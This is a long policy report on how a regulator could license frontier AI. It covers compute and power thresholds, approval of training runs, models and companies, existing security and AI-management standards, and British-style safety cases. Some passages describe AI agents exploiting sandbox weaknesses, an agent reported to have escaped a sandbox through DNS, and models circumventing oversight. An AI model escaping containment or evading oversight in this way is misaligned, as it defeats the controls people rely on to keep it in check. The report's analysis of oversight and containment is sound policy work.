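The large cluster's 100,000 chips, each running at 4×10^14 FLOP per second, together perform 4×10^19 FLOP per second. At that speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The smaller site's 20,000 kilowatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, would power about 14,300 chips, which would take about 200 days to reach the same total.

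| | Large cluster | 20-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | about 14,300 |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Rated peak, operations per second | about 10^20 | about 1.4×10^19 |
| Time to 10^25 FLOP | about 3 days | about 20 days |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | about 29 days | about 200 days |

Both sites can produce a model above the compute threshold, but the smaller one would take longer. A power threshold high enough to exempt the smaller site could therefore miss a frontier training run. A threshold of 20 megawatts would cover that site, along with many data centres that only serve customers and never train a large model.

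Speed thresholds have the same gap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and 100-gigabit networking. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress used the same speed to define a covered data centre. The 20-megawatt site has about one-seventh of that speed. President Trump later revoked the order, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

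Total compute is closer to what matters, since it does not depend on how long the run takes or how many buildings it uses. But an electricity meter can't measure it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, US and UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves.

All of these thresholds go out of date, some by becoming looser and others by becoming stricter. A fixed power limit allows more training each year as chips become more efficient. If the next chip does twice as much work per kilowatt, the 20-megawatt site needs 100 days instead of 200. A fixed compute limit becomes stricter because cheaper chips let more developers reach it. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and at that rate a frontier run from two years ago is one-sixteenth the size of today's largest.

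Supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute is popular because there are established methods for counting it, a developer can estimate it before training, and the facility's operator may be able to check it. The report still recommends against using it alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes compute as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

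One objection to compute thresholds is that developers pay for compute, so they have a strong incentive to use less of it even without regulation, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues. A developer can also obtain frontier capabilities below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, or letting the model use more compute each time someone runs it (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (2026), which takes this list from earlier research, finds that existing thresholds ignore inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but acknowledges that the result is imperfect. A regulator could not easily use that sum before training, because the developer may not yet know how heavily customers will use the model.

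These criticisms weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it as a filter. A filter can catch some harmless models, provided the next step is a brief check and not a full review, but missing dangerous models is a serious problem.

### The training run

A developer seeking approval for a training run would describe its planned size, the chips and sites, the data, any tools the model could use and the tests planned during the run. It would also state which results would make it stop the run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier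 systems, and access to the latest chips could depend on taking part.

When a regulator approves a training run, it settles the run's scale, the tools available to the model and how closely staff must watch it, but the capabilities that will emerge are much less certain. Large pre-training runs were somewhat easier to regulate because they needed scarce chips and energy that an outsider could track, and because researchers could roughly predict a model's capabilities from the inputs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), these conditions made frontier AI relatively transparent and predictable.

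Reinforcement learning can produce large gains from a small run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its R1-Zero model with 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). DeepSeek's chips were a close relative of the H100, so the 100,000-chip cluster above could do the same work in roughly an hour. It could complete nearly 700 such runs in the 29 days it needs for 10^26 FLOP.

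A regulator could not review 700 runs a month in any depth. If it reviewed only runs above 10^26 FLOP, it would see none of them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by adding the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. A model pre-trained with 9.7×10^25 FLOP would then cross the threshold if its ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute matched DeepSeek's. But if a model was already above the threshold, the total does not show whether later training has changed anything important.

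A regulator might do better to approve a programme of similar runs, with limits on tools, network access and compute, and require a new application when the developer wants to exceed them. Some evidence suggests that a developer could support such an application with forecasts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a curve to the early part of a run and uses it to predict the share of tasks the model will solve by the end. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the results closely followed the prediction. The curve predicts only success on the chosen tasks, and a reviewer would also want to know what else the model had learned.

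A run spread over several sites is less of a problem for run approval, because the developer has to coordinate it as one project even if each cloud operator sees only a part. Regulators should expect more such runs, since reinforcement learning requires fewer updates to pass between devices and is therefore easier to distribute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes. Run approval also covers a model that never goes on sale, but it would not by itself control what employees do with the model after training.

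### The model

Once a model is finished, a reviewer can examine the model itself. The developer can supply test results, a description of the safeguards and a plan for release, and officials can run their own tests. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced AI system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

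Approval at this stage can prevent misuse by customers if the tests find the dangerous capability. It comes too late to prevent theft or an escape during training. The regulator also has to assume that the developer will use the model roughly as the application describes, with similar tools and a similar amount of inference compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes whole systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI, which is sensible because software around a model can give it new abilities without changing its weights.

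Model approval doesn't depend on whether the developer trained the model in one building or six, and a cluster's hundreds of small runs matter only if they lead to a model that someone wants to release. Further reinforcement learning is much harder to handle because it changes the model, so the approval may soon describe a version that no longer exists. Nuclear operators compare each change with their safety analysis, while the FRONTIER Act uses the looser idea of a "substantial modification". A developer makes one when it significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Act's examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way. The Commerce Department would have to write the detailed criteria.

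Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the performance of a large one, raises the same question. The small model may need so little training compute that it falls below every threshold, even though it has many of the capabilities that worried the regulator.

A rule that takes effect at release does not cover internal use. OpenAI applies the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally. It applies the process to internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, but developers would still make the decision. Legislators could instead require approval before a model helps to build its successor. They would then have to define what counts as help. Lorica asks whether it would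 include a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

### The company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting with the company. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample law covers any person or firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

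They first argue that triggers based on models are weak. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less compute than the threshold.

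Even counting training compute involves awkward choices. Developers use models to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used for this. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, the regulator could count the repeated part once or twice. If models learn continuously while customers use them, training has no obvious end. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could answer these questions but doubt that the answers would last, and states might answer them differently.

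A law could take effect when a model shows dangerous properties, instead of using a compute threshold. The two authors object that a developer would then have a reason not to look for those properties. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a new risk by connecting a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons to a weaker model that knows about them.

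Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank can fail at any time and make its safe products risky, which is why much of banking regulation applies to the bank itself. The comparison fits a developer well if it keeps changing its models and runs them on its own servers. It fits less well once the developer has published the weights, because the company can no longer control how people use them.

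Regulating the company covers all four difficult cases, because the same firm is responsible for the small runs, the rented clouds, the extra training and the internal use. The regulator also doesn't need to decide what counts as a new model. It could require regular reports on capabilities found in any of the company's models, plus a report before any major decision likely to increase risk.

The approach has no obvious moment for approval, because a company is always operating, and withdrawing its licence is a drastic response to one doubtful run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the company's duties would be, which could range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. The Sanders and Casar bill is closer to the strict end. It would in effect require companies to hold a permit to work on advanced AI and give officials access to their data centres, according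 to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A regulator could also register the company and then approve its clusters and its riskier programmes of runs separately, which would let it suspend a cluster or programme without closing the company.

Companies might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in an industry with so few frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company thresholds could instead catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI, as the sample law does, removes much of that problem if the regulator can trust the companies'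 accounts.

Recent proposals combine the two kinds of trigger. The FRONTIER Act defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, over the previous 36 months, has together with its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Anthropic's proposed rules would also depend on the size of a company's models, and would cover only companies with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

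A capable developer could still fall below these limits. On the worked example's assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would raise the total, perhaps to several times that amount, but a frugal company could train such a model for well under $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer if that happens. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and expect frontier models to help with the defence.

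## The standards that exist for AI clusters, training and deployment

Inspectors need written requirements to check, whether the regulator approves a cluster, a training run or a whole company. One test of a requirement is whether two competent inspectors, working separately from the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. The NRC's 2,200°F limit for fuel tubes passes that test. If inspectors would often disagree about whether a requirement has been met, a company cannot know in advance what will pass, and the regulator may struggle to defend a refusal in court.

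Four groups of documents apply, or could apply, to a frontier developer in late 2026, covering the building, information security, the management of AI and the safety of frontier models. Most are voluntary, but a law, contract or licence can make them binding by referring to them, as the NRC does with engineering codes.

### Power, fire and cooling

The Uptime Institute, a private organisation, grades data centres in four tiers by how well they keep running. At a Tier III site, staff must be able to take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for planned work without interrupting the computers. A Tier IV site must also keep running through any single unplanned failure. Every tier requires 12 hours of generator fuel on site. Owners seek a certificate mainly because customers want one. Builders in Europe often use a separate series of standards, EN 50600, which also grades sites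 by availability.

Fire and electrical codes are more likely to have the force of law. The National Fire Protection Association, another private US body, writes the National Electrical Code, and nearly every state has adopted some edition of it. Article 645 of the code lets builders use simpler wiring in computer rooms if they meet certain conditions. One is that the room must have controls, within reach of firefighters, that disconnect all its electronic equipment. Sites that must run continuously can omit those controls if they meet further conditions, such as having qualified staff available at all times. For cooling, the engineering society ASHRAE recommends that the air entering most servers be between 18 and 27°C, and it has separate classes for liquid-cooled machines, which include many AI servers.

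Two inspectors would agree on nearly all of these requirements, because they can measure a fuel tank, shut down a pump or read a thermometer. But the standards are meant to protect people from fire and customers from interruptions. A Tier IV certificate shows that an accident is unlikely to shut a site down. A regulator worried about a dangerous training run would also need to know how quickly someone could stop it. The disconnect in the electrical code might help with that, though it is intended for firefighters.

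### Information security

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2022. A company that wants a certificate must identify its security risks and decide how to treat them. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. A private certification body checks this work and returns each year.

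The company also chooses what the certificate covers, which could be the service its customers use but not its research cluster. Two auditors would agree on whether the statement exists and whether the locks and accounts match it, but might disagree on whether the company has judged its own risks correctly.

NIST SP 800-53 is far more specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it for federal computer systems. The current version is Revision 5, published in 2020 and last updated in August 2025. It has more than a thousand controls and enhancements. Two that would be useful at a training cluster are blocking all network traffic by default, with only listed exceptions allowed, and keeping audit records on a physically separate system.

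Many of the controls contain blanks. The operator must limit consecutive failed logins, for example, but the organisation using the standard chooses the number. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, fills in many of these blanks. Once a control's blanks are filled in, two inspectors should usually agree on whether an operator complies.

Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, while private companies that follow it usually do so because a contract requires it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, points out that agencies can use several frontier models through approved cloud services. The developers can therefore sell to the government without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments, where training happens.

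NIST is working on overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including one for AI developers. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By then NIST had issued a concept paper and one discussion draft, an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) (NIST, 2026). For the developers' overlay, NIST (2025) proposes, "resources pending", matching the controls to its guidance on secure AI software and on misuse.

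### Five levels of protection for model weights

RAND's standard for weights, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
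| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also recommends measures that should roughly achieve each level. At the middle levels, a developer would keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and cut the number of people with access. At level 5, the developer would also physically limit how much data can leave the network that holds the weights.

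An inspector can check such measures but will find it much harder to establish whether the system would defeat the attacker, since nobody will spend $1 billion on a test. Two teams of hired hackers could also reach opposite conclusions if only one happened to find the weak point.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* judged level 5 out of reach without help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since been working out what reaching it would require in practice. The strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch would not reach level 5. Its baseline controls would correspond roughly to level 3, and its tougher goals roughly to levels 3 and 4.

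The levels bind a developer only if it adopts them. Google DeepMind did so in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, which recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Another company could reasonably choose different levels, so a regulator that wanted uniform protection would have to set the level for each capability itself.

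### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. It requires a company to have policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its management system. The company must also have a process for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Private bodies certify companies against the standard, and Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025.

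Two auditors would readily agree on whether the company has such a process and follows it. But the standard sets no maximum acceptable level of harm, so a company could follow an excellent process and still decide to train a dangerous model.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no certificate. Version 1.0, from January 2023, groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", the organisation decides whether the system does what it should and whether development or deployment should go ahead. This resembles a regulator's approval, except that the organisation makes the decision and chooses how much risk to tolerate. An inspector could confirm that the organisation made and recorded the decision, but the framework gives no basis for judging it wrong.

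The White House asked NIST in July 2025 to revise the framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an index page updated in September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name, along with a concept note on a version for critical infrastructure.

### Rules for frontier safety

The European Union has gone furthest in writing down what a frontier developer should do. Experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The underlying duties in the EU's AI Act bind all four companies, and signing the code is one way to show compliance.

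Some of the chapter's requirements, such as its reporting deadlines, are easy to check. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, though inspectors might argue about what is serious.

The central requirement is much looser. For each major risk, the company defines tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and explains which tier would be unacceptable and what safety margin it will keep. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. In the opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the code specifies when companies must disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant and gives them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Two companies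 could therefore set different limits for the same risk and both comply.

Europe's harmonised standards were supposed to be more precise. A company that follows these technical standards gets a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a set for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the two bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Even when complete, the set will be of little use at a training cluster, because it covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk based on how people use them, such as in hiring or education, and not the training of general-purpose models.

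In the United States, guidance on testing comes mainly from CAISSI, the part of NIST formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* says that CAISSI develops guidelines, helps industry with voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISSI's draft guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

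Other governments are at a similar stage. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of practices from a network of government bodies that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The members also listed questions they had not settled.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a document closer to an inspector's checklist. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling accidents while a developer trains or tests AI agents, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include notifying the government and confirming that containment works before agents resume.

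According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should grant agents the least access they need, run them on infrastructure they discard after one use, and send their network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. Developers should design these controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. A run should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk.

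The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If an outsider tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies treat the action as instructed and classify it as a cybersecurity matter instead. This distinction could be hard to apply after the fact. If an agent breaks into another company's servers during a hacking test, it was told to hack, and inspectors would have to agree on what that instruction covered.

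NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and to examine what developers should log, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop that informed these plans warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold too quickly for human responders.

Developers' own frameworks fill many of the remaining gaps. Under OpenAI's framework, the company judges whether a model has reached the "High" threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. In 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives the frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices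 while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be.

The frameworks are not easy to compare. A review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together draw on at least six security standards and guides. The companies also differ in how they test capabilities and when they tighten security.

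### What two inspectors would agree on

The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on the wording of each document.

| Document | Author | Who must follow it | Example of a requirement | Would two inspectors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre tiers | Uptime Institute | Owners who want a certificate | 12 hours of generator fuel | Yes |
| National Electrical Code | National Fire Protection Association | Builders, where a state or city adopts it | A disconnect for the computer room, under Article 645 | Yes |
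| Temperature guidelines | ASHRAE | Nobody, unless a contract includes them | Air entering servers at 18–27°C | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | ISO and IEC | Companies that want a certificate | Justify each control left out | On the paperwork, less on the risks |
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | NIST | Federal agencies, and companies under contract | Block network traffic by default | Usually, once someone fills in the blanks |
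| AI overlays for SP 800-53 | NIST | Nobody | None yet for frontier developers | Nothing to check |
| Security levels for weights | RAND | Developers that adopt them | Physically limit outgoing data, at level 5 | On the measures, not on whether an attack would fail |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Companies that want a certificate | Assess effects on people and society | On whether the assessment exists, less on its quality |
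| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | Nobody | Decide whether development should proceed | On whether there was a decision, not on its merits |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Experts appointed by the AI Office | Companies that sign | Report a serious security breach within five days | On deadlines, not on acceptable risk |
| European harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Nobody; they are voluntary | A quality management system, in draft | Does not cover frontier training |
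| Evaluation guidance | CAISSI | Nobody | State the statistical model behind a result | On whether the developer states one, less on the choice |
| Practices for agent incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody | Send agents' traffic through a monitored gateway | On the gateway, less on the remaining risk |
| Developers' frameworks | Each developer | The developer, with some legal force in California | Adequate safeguards for a "High" model | Rarely |

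A regulator could start enforcing the building rules and much of SP 800-53 immediately. It would need to extend the security controls to the training cluster and set the parameters they leave open, but neither task requires new science. Enforcement gets harder as the rules move from the machines to the model's behaviour.

### How much harm, how much testing, how much isolation

FAA guidance gives a maximum rate for catastrophic failures of aircraft, but none of the documents in the table gives one for harmful actions by an AI agent. One objection to setting such a limit for AI is that harmful actions vary too much, from sending a rude email to copying the model's weights. A regulator could address this by setting separate limits for separate kinds of harm, but showing that a model met them would take a great deal of testing.

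If testers run an agent 1,000 times independently and see no harmful action, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000. A company that ran the agent a million times a day could still see up to 3,000 harmful actions daily. For the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs in conditions that resembled real use. An inspector who accepted 1,000 runs, or required three million, would be applying their own limit on the rate of harmful actions.

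They could also disagree about what a test result means. OpenAI trains its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model declines a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, testers cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, as Martino Lena notes, which risks overstating what the model can do but makes the company less likely to miss a danger. If the model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes, 57 per cent if testers leave them out, and 40 per cent if they count as failures. A regulator that set a limit of 50 per cent would also have to specify the scoring method.

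Chance also affects the score. NIST's paper AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 80 per cent. But if the tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, its score on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. If the limit were 85 per cent, one inspector could pass the model on its score while another could say the test was too small to show whether the model was under the limit.

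Better statistics would settle some of these arguments, but not how much danger is acceptable. Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She would have the AI Office list the points in a model's lifecycle at which developers make value judgements, and require developers to explain each choice in a comparable form. Inspectors would learn more, but they would still lack grounds for refusal.

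The ten practices tell developers to expect agents to find holes in a sandbox's isolation, but they do not specify how many hours of attempted escape, by which agents or human testers, a sandbox should withstand before a run may start. Isolation is largely network engineering, and two inspectors could agree on whether a sandbox has a gateway and a list of permitted destinations. But an inspector who checked only those might have passed the OpenAI sandbox from which an agent escaped through DNS in September, while one who also tested DNS might have failed it.

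### Lessons from seven US security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied how seven regimes in other American industries get companies to follow security standards: those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, health records and payment cards. They also drew on FedRAMP. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mostly in early 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

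The regimes needed clear requirements, independent verification, penalties, and an overseer with enough authority and staff. Where one of these was weak, compliance tended to suffer. The paper could not establish which regime produced the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the companies are.

Their clearest evidence is against letting companies vouch for themselves. The health department at first relied largely on organisations to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication. It now requires many of them to pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers testing the scanners used to check payment-card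 security found that some missed known weaknesses, so merchants could obtain certificates despite serious unresolved problems.

Overseers also lacked sufficient authority or staff. The electricity industry's standards body could not enforce its standards until Congress gave it the power to do so in 2005. The number of investigators for health records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority over those plants expired in 2023. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, which the paper counts as an advantage, but its guidance would go out of date much sooner.

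Most of the regimes mix prescriptive standards, which state what a company must do, with goal-setting rules, which state the result it must achieve. A security manager interviewed for the paper said that prescriptive standards for classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees said that such standards were too rigid and encouraged box-ticking. For example, a rule that every site must have a fence makes little sense for a university laboratory that stores dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. Goal-setting rules would let the university lock that building instead. But an official must then judge whether the lock is good enough, and the paper acknowledges that such judgements are subjective.

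From this comparison they draw four options for securing frontier AI.

- Government enforcement. Congress would give CAISSI, under a new name, power to set and enforce security standards. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would submit a security plan and face inspections and attempted break-ins by government hackers. The regulator could fine them or halt training.
- Conditions on federal sales. An extension of FedRAMP would authorise developers whose models agencies use, after an outside assessment. A developer that did not want government business could ignore it.
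- Industry certification. A consortium of developers would write the standards, send in auditors and publish a list of certified companies. It would have little hold over a company that declined to join.
- Voluntary cooperation. Companies would regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence about attackers, security testing and staff vetting.

The paper rates government enforcement highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. It rates voluntary cooperation lowest on both, but as the lightest burden. These ratings are the authors' own judgement. The paper says the choice of approach should depend on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI could become and on whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect their models.

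The government-enforced option depends on standards that do not exist yet. Its baseline would come from NIST's standards on AI security "when developed", and the developers' overlay is still only a plan. One goal would be to prevent sophisticated state hackers from stealing or tampering with weights. An inspector could fail a developer after a known theft, but until then would have to judge whether the developer's plan was good enough. If Congress passed such a law now, the new regulator would have to write its own baseline before it could begin inspections.

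## How a regulator can judge safety without mature engineering standards

In June 2026, the US government was deciding which frontier models the public could use, and developers did not know how to satisfy it. Officials had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, apparently at the officials' request. An executive order had created a testing programme that was officially voluntary, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it worked as compulsory licensing. He wrote that nobody knew the requirements, including the officials.

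He expected the government to refuse every release until it had a standard that gave it some confidence. An official who approves a dangerous model without a pass mark has no standard to cite in defense of the decision. Companies also cannot plan. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so the length of a review can determine whether the model recovers its cost at all.

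A company that gets the stricter of two inspectors will also struggle to prove in court that the decision was arbitrary, because judges usually start from the agency's own criteria. The White House did not plan to publish details of the testing framework it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist thought there was little to hide, because nobody yet had a real standard.

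A regulator without mature engineering standards could require each company to argue that its own facility is safe, hold companies to rules they wrote themselves, issue rough minimum standards and revise them often, or wait. It could also combine these approaches.

### Britain's safety cases

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) writes few detailed engineering rules. It attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Most of them state what the operator must achieve or control and let it choose the method, an approach called goal-setting regulation. One condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the operator must base its operating limits on that case.

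Suppose an operator wants to load a new type of fuel. Its engineers claim that the fuel will stay intact in every accident they have considered. They divide this claim into smaller ones about temperature, cooling and control, and support each with tests and calculations. Colleagues who did not write this safety case check it first. ONR's specialists then examine a sample of it, concentrating on the parts that matter most, and can withhold permission to load the fuel until they are satisfied.

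British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also work from published principles that include numerical targets. Under these, the annual risk of death from accidents at a site should normally be no more than 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public nearby, and the goal is 1 in a million.

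Safety cases are attractive for AI mainly because the regulator does not have to know in advance how to make a new technology safe. The company, which knows its system best, has to explain why it is safe, and an unfamiliar design requires a new argument instead of a new regulation. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case and that goals replace many of the detailed rules.

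AI researchers have begun to work out what such a case would contain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but would ideally like a case to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties every such case to a given context, so a new use of the same agent would need a new argument.

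A safety case can also be wrong even when it is long and orderly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved and had not made this clear to the ministry.

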